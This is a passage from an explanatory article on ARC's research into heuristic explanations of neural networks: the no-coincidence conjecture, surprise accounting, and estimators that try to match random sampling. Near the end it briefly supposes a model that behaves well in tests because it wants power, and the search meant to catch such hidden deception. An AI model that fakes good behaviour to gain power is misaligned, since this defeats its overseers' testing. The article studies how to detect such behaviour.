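One of Christiano and colleagues' own estimates also failed. A graph is a set of points joined by links, which in this case had weights, and they wanted to estimate the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point once. They imagined picking links at random, with heavier links more likely to be picked. This worked well on many graphs, but when a few links were much heavier than the rest, it did worse than the crudest estimate available, because it often picked the same heavy link twice, which can't happen on a real round trip. Correcting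 for repeated links fixed the problem. This example is closer than the number theory to what ARC hopes to do with networks, because the researchers saw an estimate fail and then found the relation they had missed.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

Neyman gives Chebyshev's bias as an example of an apparent coincidence that turned out to have a reason. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1, though one might expect a tie. The informal explanation is that the natural balance holds for primes counted together with their squares. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave 3 to compensate. Mathematicians could prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the primes are spread.

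On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers a generalization to a family of related functions, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). This removes one of the assumptions behind the usual proof of Chebyshev's bias. That proof also assumes that the zeros of these functions have no unexpected relations to one another, which the Riemann hypothesis does not imply.

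The result also bears on Winer's example of numbers with an even or odd count of prime factors. His estimator presumed that the +1s and −1s behave like unrelated coin flips, which was right for estimating their average. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that their running total up to N grows barely faster than √N, as it would for coin flips.

This is good evidence for trusting default estimates, but it bears less on the no-coincidence principle. The primes turned out to be about as irregular as the default predicts, so there is nothing surprising to explain. If the hypothesis had been false, ARC would have needed a reason for that.

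The proof does show that a proof can be far longer than the argument that makes a statement believable. Here that argument is one sentence, "The signs behave like coin flips." Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the computer-checked proof runs to about 17 million lines and that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Much shorter proofs may exist. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in November that a human proof was emerging while mathematicians were still checking the AI's.

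### Three awkward cases

Matolcsi says that ARC's team went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement itself. He names three exceptions.

The Basel problem is to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which equals π²/6. Euler found this by treating sin(x)/x as a polynomial with infinitely many factors, one for each zero, and comparing coefficients. His argument takes only a few lines, but it needs the sine function, which doesn't appear in the problem. It also needs some way to exclude bad uses of the same method, because multiplying sin(x)/x by e^(x²) leaves its zeros unchanged but makes the comparison give a negative sum. A formal language for heuristic arguments would have to allow Euler's version and rule out the other.

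Jacobi's four-square theorem counts the ways to write a positive whole number as a sum of four squares, with different orders and signs counted separately. There are eight times as many ways as the sum of the number's divisors that are not multiples of 4. For 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, so there are 96 ways. A heuristic argument that corrects for each prime, much like the one for twin primes, gives the same formula. Such arguments normally give only an approximate count, but this formula is exact for every number. The usual explanation of why it is exact relies on the theory of modular forms, which takes far longer to set out than the theorem.

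In both cases an explanation exists, and Matolcsi only doubts that it is as simple as the statement it explains. This is hard to judge without a formal language for measuring how simple each one is. The Hadamard conjecture is a bigger problem for ARC, because the team could not find any simple argument for it.

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4, but a crude use of the presumption of independence predicts that none exist beyond about size 40. For example, a table with 668 rows and columns can be filled in 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways, but it has 222,778 pairs of rows, and two random rows agree in exactly half their places only about 3% of the time. Even after allowing for a parity effect that doubles most of these chances, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this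 size is about 2⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They don't run out. People find large ones by building in symmetries that make many of the conditions hold together, and those symmetries explain why the particular matrix works. Nobody has explained why such a pattern should exist at every multiple of 4. According to Matolcsi, ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He calls this an awkward belief to have at the foundation of an alignment agenda.

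Size 668 was the smallest open case until August 2026, when Alpöge announced a matrix of that size and others that filled all the gaps up to 2000. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes these matrices, which Alpöge found with colleagues and Claude. Epoch AI's *Open problems* provisionally lists the 668 problem as solved by AI. The matrices make ARC's position slightly harder to defend, because they rule out small counterexamples without supplying a general argument. A longer list of successes is also inductive evidence, which ARC doesn't accept as an explanation.

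### A conjecture about circuits

The words "outrageous" and "reason" are too vague for anyone to prove or refute the principle, so ARC formulated a precise version in 2023, which Neyman published in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never turn two different inputs into the same output. Such a circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. A random one has n² layers of n gates each, with the wires connected at random and every gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

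The circuit has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends that way, so the probability that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about a thousand of the million or so inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the final zeros into ones, and anyone can see this from its gates.

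The conjecture is that an efficient algorithm V, called the verifier, can recognize every such reason. V reads a circuit C and a string π, and its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. V has to satisfy two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

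V could meet either condition alone by always accepting or always rejecting. To meet both, it has to distinguish circuits that have the property from ordinary ones.

ARC chose this odd property because simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits with a single output bit that is always 1. A verifier needs no explanation to check that property, since it can run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it sees only 1s. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on nearly every input, so the property would not have been surprising. With n zeros at the end, sampling is useless for large n, because a circuit might have millions of inputs that violate the property and a tester would never find them.

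### Why the verifier doesn't need a proof

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, π would have to work as a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a search has no solution, a short proof can show it. Most complexity theorists think this claim is false. ARC avoids the problem by letting V make mistakes on rare circuits.

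Neyman gives an example where V can't avoid them. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only the scrambled part matters, and it has 2ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we expect one such output. The chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits therefore have the property and some don't, with nothing else to tell them apart. V has to accept all of those that do, so the observation that the first n bits stay the same should be enough for it. That observation doesn't prove that a circuit has the property, but it raises the probability from e^(−2ⁿ) to 37%, so the property is no longer an outrageous coincidence.

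The exact figure of 99% matters little, because *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. ARC expects that π need be only slightly longer than the circuit, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture makes.

Whether something is surprising also depends on how many things could have happened. In the comments on the conjecture, Hilton suggests measuring this by the length of the description. Ten bits can pick out about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen without any particular reason. Likewise, with n = 10, a chance of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ amounts to about 1,500 bits of surprise, but describing a standard random circuit takes on the order of 20,000 bits. Enormous numbers of these circuits must therefore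 have the property by luck. The conjecture is about large n, where 2ⁿ outgrows any polynomial and luck can no longer explain the property.

### What counts as surprising in a random network

Stating the same conjecture for neural networks requires knowing what a network with random weights normally does. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when such a network behaves like a random function, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. This depends on the fixed function φ that the network applies after each multiplication.

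They followed two inputs through a very wide network and calculated how strongly their activations correlate at each layer. If the correlation is k at one layer, then at the next it is

C(k) = E[φ(z₁) φ(z₂)] / E[φ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard bell-curve variables with correlation k, and z is one such variable on its own. Two unrelated inputs have k = 0, so they stay unrelated only if C(0) = 0. Since C(0) equals E[φ(z)]² / E[φ(z)²], this happens exactly when φ averages to zero over the bell curve. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that with any nonlinear φ of this kind, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. With any other φ it settles at a positive value.

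The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, meets the condition, but ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. In a random ReLU network, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1 as layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. If a trained ReLU network did the same, that would need no special explanation, whereas in a tanh network it would be a huge coincidence. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU's output makes it meet the condition too.

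Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a version of ARC's conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has their property if no input made up of +1s and −1s gives an output in which every entry is negative. About 37% of random networks should have this property by luck, because there are 2ⁿ such inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so we expect one all-negative output on average. No verifier could accept all of those networks and also reject 99% of random networks. Asking about only the first half of the outputs would make the property rare enough, with a chance of about e^(−2^(n/2)).

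Their theorem relies on an approximation for wide networks and covers only untrained networks. It shows that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. A network might need to be exponentially wide to match that. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### How good the evidence is

The main evidence for the principle is the record of heuristic arguments in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that an expert could for more than 90%. When default estimates have failed, as with the cubes, people have often found out why.

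They warned against taking those percentages too seriously, because without a formal language a researcher can be convinced too easily. The choice of examples is a bigger problem. A conjecture usually becomes famous because someone saw a pattern and had some idea of why it might hold, so coincidences would rarely get names or Wikipedia pages. Number theory may also be tidier than the weights of a language model.

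There is little direct evidence about circuits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) experimented with small reversible circuits, and Neyman reports that, for one way of generating them, the circuits with the property had a structure that made the reason immediately obvious. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for complicated reasons. The sceptical note *refuting NCP* suggests that the principle should hold for many "squishy systems", roughly meaning compressible ones, but fail in general. If so, ARC's plan could still work if trained networks are squishy enough. Winer wrote for ARC that, as of June 2026, it didn't have a single non-trivial example in which it fully understood the structure and how to use it. He said that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

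A counterexample to the informal principle would be hard to recognize. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π and nobody could say why, a believer could reply that the reason was still undiscovered, as ARC has to say about the Hadamard conjecture. The formal version is better in this respect, though nobody could refute it just by producing a strange circuit. They would need a proof that the circuit has the property, and if the proof were short, V could accept it as the explanation. Neyman answers that a refutation could show that every possible verifier misses some circuit with the property, without identifying the circuit. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and move to a different research direction, unless the conjecture failed only because of its wording.

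A proof of the conjecture would help ARC less than a refutation would hurt it. "Polynomial length" allows π to be as long as the square of the circuit's size, or 10²⁴ numbers for a network with a trillion weights. ARC needs an explanation about as large as the network, and a way to find that explanation.

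## Scoring an explanation

A search for better explanations needs a way to rank them. ARC hopes to search by gradient descent, which requires a loss, a single number that falls as the explanation improves. ARC and researchers it supports have worked on four such scores.

### Proof length and tightness of the bound

Proofs about a network vary in length and in how much they guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured both for proofs about very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They trained 151 of these networks, from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of inputs right.

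The researchers worked out how one network finds the largest number in a list. It gives each number a share of its attention, and each step up in size multiplies that share by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares, so it nearly always outputs the largest one. The other networks worked the same way.

Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 strategies for proving that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The crudest runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter one uses the fact that if a network of this design is right on certain simple inputs, each made from at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full input they came from. The shortest proofs also use the way attention grows with the size of the number.

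| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only the simple inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Running every input assumes no structure, so it leaves about a billion numbers, 64 outputs for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained, which suggests that a short proof requires understanding. Short proofs also added to the understanding of the network. For example, replacing every row of one table with the average row hardly weakened the guarantee, so that part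 of the network must barely depend on the last number in the list.

Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simple description more closely. A score should reward a closer fit, so proof length and tightness together are a reasonable way to grade an explanation of a small network.

A simple description leaves some errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose that 10,000 errors, each 0.001 in size and either positive or negative, add up in one output. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign has to allow for a total of 10.

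In the transformers, Gross and colleagues replaced three of the weight tables with simplified versions, each close to the original. The worst-case error from combining the three was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that often the only short explanation for why such errors stay small is that they have no pattern.

Larger networks have more parts, so a proof has to rule out more possible interactions. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. Any proof about the later neuron would have to show that no "anti-curve" neuron cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers assume that there isn't one until somebody finds it. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in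 the long run, and prefers to make the same kind of assumption explicitly.

### Estimating the errors instead

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a transformer of the same design that takes ten different numbers instead of four. It has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to check. Wu's method tracks each intermediate quantity as a list of ten values, one for each tenth of its distribution. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten.

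After about three seconds, the method estimated that the network assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.99992. The measured figure was 0.99990. This looks far better than the proofs' 70% or 95%, but the tasks differ, and a proof can never overstate how well a network performs. Wu's estimate did so slightly, putting the chance of error at 8 in 100,000 when the true figure was 10.

One close estimate could also be luck, so Wu repeated the test on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to their weights. The estimates tracked the true figures but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Because such an estimate comes with no guarantee, it can't be scored by length and tightness, so ARC needed another way to score the explanation behind it.

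### Counting surprise

ARC's proposal was to measure the simplicity and the accuracy of an explanation in the same unit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The score is the sum of two amounts of surprise. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, which increases whenever something in it works out for no stated reason. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation. A lower total is better.

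ARC illustrated this with a circuit of eight inputs, and the same design works with ten. The circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, and it outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. Here are four ways to account for that:

- No explanation: 0 + 1,024 = 1,024 bits
- An exhaustive check: 1,024 + 0 = 1,024 bits
- The last gate is an OR: 1 + 1,024 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 426 bits
- The two halves mirror each other: 29 + 0 = 29 bits

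With no explanation, every output could as easily have been 0 as 1, so each of the 1,024 inputs adds one bit of surprise. An exhaustive check removes all doubt about the output, but it consists of 1,024 results that each came out as 1 for no stated reason, so it moves the surprise into the explanation without reducing it. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit of surprise, because the gate could have been an AND, but raises the expected chance of a 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

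The best explanation uses the circuit's layout. The ten inputs feed a tree of nine gates in the top half and another such tree in the bottom half, and the last gate joins the two. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The NOTs also match in a fixed pattern. The bottom half therefore always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be 1. Checking this takes nine bits for the pairs of gates, 19 for the pairs of places where a NOT could go, and one for the final OR.

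A search that looks for quick improvements could easily miss that explanation, because the step that leads to it barely lowers the total. In ARC's version with eight inputs, noticing the pattern of NOTs alone lowers the total only from 107.25 to 107.17 bits, because stating the pattern takes almost as many bits as it saves. Only the pattern of ANDs and ORs brings the total down to 23 bits.

Even when an explanation has a low score, another may score lower. In the circuit with ten inputs, three of the four possible combinations of AND and OR in each mirrored pair would keep the output at 1. An explanation needs to record only that no pair has the fourth combination, which takes about 0.4 bits per pair instead of one. This lowers the total to about 24 bits.

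ARC decides when to stop by comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimisation. In *AlgZoo*, ARC's set of tiny trained networks, a network is fully understood when the estimate's total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that selected the network. If someone built the circuit by deliberately mirroring one half, they used 29 bits, so the 29-bit explanation is enough. If they instead drew circuits of this layout at random until one always output 1, they would succeed at least once in about 14 million draws. That is at most 24 bits of optimisation, so the same explanation would not be enough.

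Calculating the score requires knowing how the network was produced. For a trained network, the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on the amount of optimisation that produced it. The actual amount can be much lower, because a network that would work equally well with slightly different weights took less selection to find. ARC has produced a plausible count only for very small networks.

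The score treats memorised facts sensibly, because a copy of the table is a good enough explanation unless something else has lower total surprise. It also discourages cherry-picking. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and an explanation calculates only the positive ones. An estimator that assumes the rest average zero would return 500, when the true sum is 0. Surprise accounting wouldn't correct the estimate, but it would add to the explanation's total surprise for 500 calculations that all came out the same way. An empty explanation would lead to the right answer and score far better.

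Counting bits of surprise is hard in practice. Wu never finished the count for the ten-number transformer, but strongly suspected that the argument exceeded its surprise budget. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC had made some progress with bits of surprise, but had always been confused about why an explanation needed to meet that particular standard.

### Errors that an estimator can't predict

Surprise accounting also largely takes the estimator G as given, but the same arguments can lead to different estimates depending on how G combines them. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule that a reasonable G would have to obey, starting from the idea that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

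Take the sixth decimal digit of each of √101, √102 and so on up to √120, and add the 20 digits. Without calculating any of them, G should expect an average of 4.5 per digit and a total of 90. Shown that the first digit is 5, it should raise its estimate to 90.5. After all 20 digits it reaches the true total, 78. But it should never know beforehand which way the next digit will move it, because then it ought to have moved already. As a formula, with Π′ a smaller set of arguments and Π a larger set that contains it,

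G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The formula concerns G's estimates of its own output. G could pass by recognizing questions that ask for these estimates and giving the required answer. The formula also doesn't specify what G should return on an ordinary problem.

The researchers therefore tried a more concrete rule, which they called accuracy. Choose a distribution of problems Y, and require G's errors to have no correlation with some simple predictor X across that distribution:

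E[(Y − G(Y)) · X] = 0.

If this fails, adding some multiple of X to G's answers would improve them. Tests of the rule on two problems each exposed a different weakness.

One problem was to estimate the average product of many correlated bell-curve variables. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to pair the variables off, and 20 variables already allow about 655 million pairings. Two arguments might each give an efficient way to add up a different set of these pairings. The best weighted combination of the two depends on how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating this is #P-hard, so complexity theorists expect that no fast algorithm can do it. They found an approximate method, but it can become extremely slow when the arguments overlap heavily.

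The other was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add the products for all such choices. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three quick estimates come from presuming independence in different ways:

row estimate: ½ × (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 10.5

column estimate: ½ × (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 12

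whole-table estimate: (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)² / 8 = 12.5

A natural way to merge the three estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-table estimate. This gives 10.08, which is closer to the true value than any of the three, but the method breaks the accuracy rule. A weighted sum of the three can satisfy the rule, but it gives an impossible negative answer for some tables with no negative entries. The researchers could not find a natural method that avoided both faults.

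They also objected that the choice of distribution was arbitrary, and they rejected accuracy as a requirement. They still thought a good estimator should obey some version of the principle, but they had no version that satisfied them.

### Modelling the activations

The same paper ends with a different proposal. Instead of treating π as a list of arguments to merge, ARC could treat it as a statistical model of the network's activations, with a distribution Pₖ for each layer k. The loss would have two terms. One measures consistency, meaning how well each layer's distribution matches the result of passing the previous layer's distribution through the weights. The other measures how well the model explains the behaviour in question. Schematically,

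loss(π) = Σₖ D(Fₖ(Pₖ), Pₖ₊₁) + λ · (behaviour left unexplained),

where Fₖ is the network's calculation from layer k to the next, D measures the gap between two distributions, and λ sets the balance between the terms.

Gradient descent could lower a loss like this, so it is closer to a usable training signal than an accounting of surprise by hand. A model of normal activations could also help with anomaly detection, since unusual internal activity would stand out against it. But Christiano and colleagues still needed a family of distributions rich enough to describe any network and a loss whose minimum is a good explanation.

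The simplest family, bell curves, fails after a single step. Suppose a standard bell-curve input passes through ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The closest bell curve has the right mean and variance, but it gives about a 25% chance of a negative output, which can't occur. The fit is much worse for rare events. The output exceeds 3 about 13 times in 10,000, while the fitted curve predicts about 4 times in a million.

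Balancing the terms is also difficult. If λ is large, the search could produce an explanation in which the last layer behaves well but which is somewhat inconsistent with the layers before it. If λ is small, the search could produce an explanation that omits a dangerous mechanism that rarely operates, because leaving it out barely changes the average consistency. ARC has not published a form of the loss that solves this.

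### Error for a given amount of computing

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard, judging an explanation by the estimates it makes possible. Hilton prefers this standard because its importance is obvious, since an explanation that can't support good estimates has no clear use.

A mechanistic estimator G, given a suitable explanation π, should be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same time. Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. If the requirement applied only to the network's average output, it would be easy to meet by writing the answer into π. An average of 0.4900, for example, takes about 14 bits to store, and G could read it out without analyzing the network.

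The Alignment Research Center therefore splits the network's input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. G has to estimate the average output over x for a context chosen at random. The matching sampling principle then says that for every network design M there is an estimator G, such that for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, no longer than some fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

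- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes no longer than some fixed multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G is mechanistic.

The repair works only when there are too many possible questions for π to list all the answers. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ questions, and no explanation the size of the network could list every answer. With ten bits there are only 1,024 questions, and the list would fit easily.

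ARC requires accuracy only on average over c because some contexts are too hard. For example, c could be a program that the network runs, and π can't explain a program chosen after π was written. But an average tolerates rare failures. Suppose the outputs are 0 or 1, split evenly in nearly every context, and G has time for 10,000 runs. The principle then allows G to be completely wrong in about one context in 40,000 if it is exact in the others. The result also depends on the distribution of contexts, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that counted against the accuracy rule.

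ARC explains why it believes matching sampling is possible with the example of a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. A simple presumption of independence gives an estimate of 50%, and ten thousand samples would probably reveal the difference. ARC thinks the difference must have a source that π can include. For example, two parts of the circuit might use the same input, as in the formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Treating the two halves as independent gives a 1/16 probability that the formula is true, but the correct probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice.

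The circuit might instead depend on only ten of its inputs and, by chance, output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π identifies those ten inputs, and G runs the circuit on their combinations. With time for only 512 runs, G checks half the combinations and assumes 50% for the rest. Its squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. ARC requires only that G match sampling because such unstructured detail leaves little to exploit. It expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

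Squared error is a poor measure of how well a method estimates the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and G has time for a million runs. The expected squared error of sampling is 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller, even though it provides no information about the danger. Its error stays smaller until G has time for about a billion runs, enough for the catastrophe to occur about once on average.

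In its 2024 experiments on rare outputs, ARC used a different measure, the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This is zero when the estimate q equals the true probability p, and infinite when q is zero. If p is one in a billion, an estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one a thousand times too low scores about 992. The measure prevents a method from scoring well by always guessing zero, but computing either score requires knowing p. In those experiments, Hilton and Wu ran each network a billion times to find it, using ten thousand times the computing budget of the methods they were testing. This is feasible for a small test network, but for a real catastrophe that sampling can't detect, researchers have no true figure to train π against.

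### One estimator for every program

The matching sampling principle covers every network design, including one that acts as a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. The weights of this network encode an arbitrary program, which the network runs for up to a million steps. For this design, the principle implies that a single G can estimate the average output of any such program, given an explanation not much longer than the program. Solving this case would solve all the others, because any network can be rewritten as a program with only a fixed amount of extra text.

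In one variant, G gets no explanation. The program becomes the random context c, and G has to match sampling on average over programs. As ε shrinks, the allowed average error shrinks to zero, so G must eventually get every program right, and it would have to find each program's structure on its own. ARC calls this claim arguably bold. But it requires little of G on any one program at first, because a particular program of 1,000 bits makes up only 1 part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the average. G could be wrong about that program until it had time for something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, a wait that an explanation is meant to avoid.

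G isn't required to check that π is true, either. Suppose someone tried many random networks and kept the one with the strangest average output. Its weights might contain no compact sign of this, so π could only include the claim without support. To verify such claims, G might need extra time proportional to the number of weights, a trillionfold increase for the largest networks. ARC would rather have G trust π and get assurance from the process that produced π. In a later version of the principle, that process monitors the network's training.

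### What "mechanistic" means

Ordinary sampling already meets the principle's requirements on time and error. The only new requirement is therefore that G be mechanistic, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton says that ARC's researchers can judge most cases confidently and that few borderline ones remain, but an outsider couldn't check their judgments.

Winer's rule against extrapolating from observed behaviour is meant to cover indirect sampling too. Suppose G calculates a statistical model of layer 4 from the weights, draws 100 samples from that model, and finds that two later neurons rise and fall together. G may not assume that they do so in general, even though it never sampled a real input. The same holds for any object that G constructs from the network, however complicated. Otherwise G could hide an ordinary sampling step inside a long calculation.

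Winer adds a looser idea, which he suspects is weaker than the rule. A mechanistic method breaks a frightening object into pieces that can't combine to do harm. A single neuron is too simple to produce deception, but deception could arise from interactions among many. The pieces therefore have to be simple, and they must appear independent of one another to a well-informed observer with limited computing time.

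His prime-factor example uses the function λ, which is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd count. The example assumes that λ averages zero and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center in June 2026, noted that mathematicians could prove the first assumption and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

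Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis that November, after Winer wrote, but their proof settles only part of the second assumption. The resulting limit on the running total of λ is enough for the estimator's average. It also makes the values uncorrelated when averaged over all pairs of numbers, since the square of the total is the sum of all the products λ(i)λ(j). But a small total doesn't make particular values independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 has a running total that never exceeds 1, yet each value determines the next. Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are unrelated, but this isn't known to follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so an estimator would still have to presume it to estimate the average of λ(i)λ(i + 1).

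The function also shows how extrapolation can fail. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, from 1 to any number above 1, the function never takes the value +1 more often than −1. This is true up to 906,150,256 and false at the next number. Someone who treated the values as coin flips would have expected the lead to change eventually.

### Several virtues and one number

Philosophers have long doubted that a single scale can rank explanations. In the 1970s Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities of a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists who accept the whole list can still disagree about which theory is better, because no rule determines how much each quality should count.

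ARC's scores each weigh simplicity, accuracy and scope differently. Surprise accounting gives a bit of simplicity the same weight as a bit of accuracy. The matching sampling principle limits the length of π and G's running time, then scores only the error. It gives some credit for scope, because G is tested on many questions. None of ARC's scores rewards an idea for working on other networks. Gross and colleagues found their account of attention by studying one transformer, and it then helped to prove bounds for all 151. A person would count this strongly in the account's favour, but a score calculated separately for each network would leave it out.

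Hilton's standard avoids most of the disagreement by judging explanations for a single purpose. If π is used only to help estimate the probability of a catastrophe, its other virtues matter only as far as they improve the estimate. This argument is less convincing for anomaly detection. An explanation in which the diamond is safe and one in which the guard has tampered with the cameras could have equal errors, and the owner would need to know which was true.

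## Directing the search to what matters

Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a score it trusted, it would have to decide where to direct the search, because a trained network contains far more explainable facts than any developer would be willing to explain. ARC calls this problem capacity allocation. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* set out a plan that depended on explaining "important model behaviors", and called this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Two years later, ARC still expected that explaining every aspect of a model well would be too hard, and it wanted a loss that rewarded good explanations only where behaviour could be catastrophic.

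In the plan Matolcsi describes, the search gets a fixed percentage of the compute used to train the model, small enough that a company would accept it for the sake of safety. The search builds the explanation piece by piece, starting with whatever is easiest to explain and most important as measured by the loss. ARC hoped the search would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. But if the budget covers a tenth of what there is to explain, and the loss doesn't rank the dangerous part above the rest, the search has about a one in ten chance of reaching it.

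The language of explanations would also have to make the dangerous part easy for the search to find. Suppose a model behaves well in tests because it wants power and has worked out that good behaviour will help it get some. Matolcsi says the search should be able to split "the model behaves well in tests" into those two smaller claims and get a better score for doing so. He knew of no plan for such a language. The circuit with mirrored halves is a discouraging example, because the first step towards its best explanation hardly changed the score.

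### The price of rediscovering Newton

Matolcsi's model that knows about apples and the Moon, but has no theory of gravity, shows where the budget might go. Suppose it has learned that falling objects gain 9.8 metres per second every second, that the Moon's distance is 60 times the Earth's radius, and that the Moon takes 27.3 days to go round. An explanation can simply list these numbers. But if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be

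9.8 / 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second per second,

and something that far away with that acceleration takes a little over 27 days to complete an orbit. The theory makes the last number on the list unnecessary.

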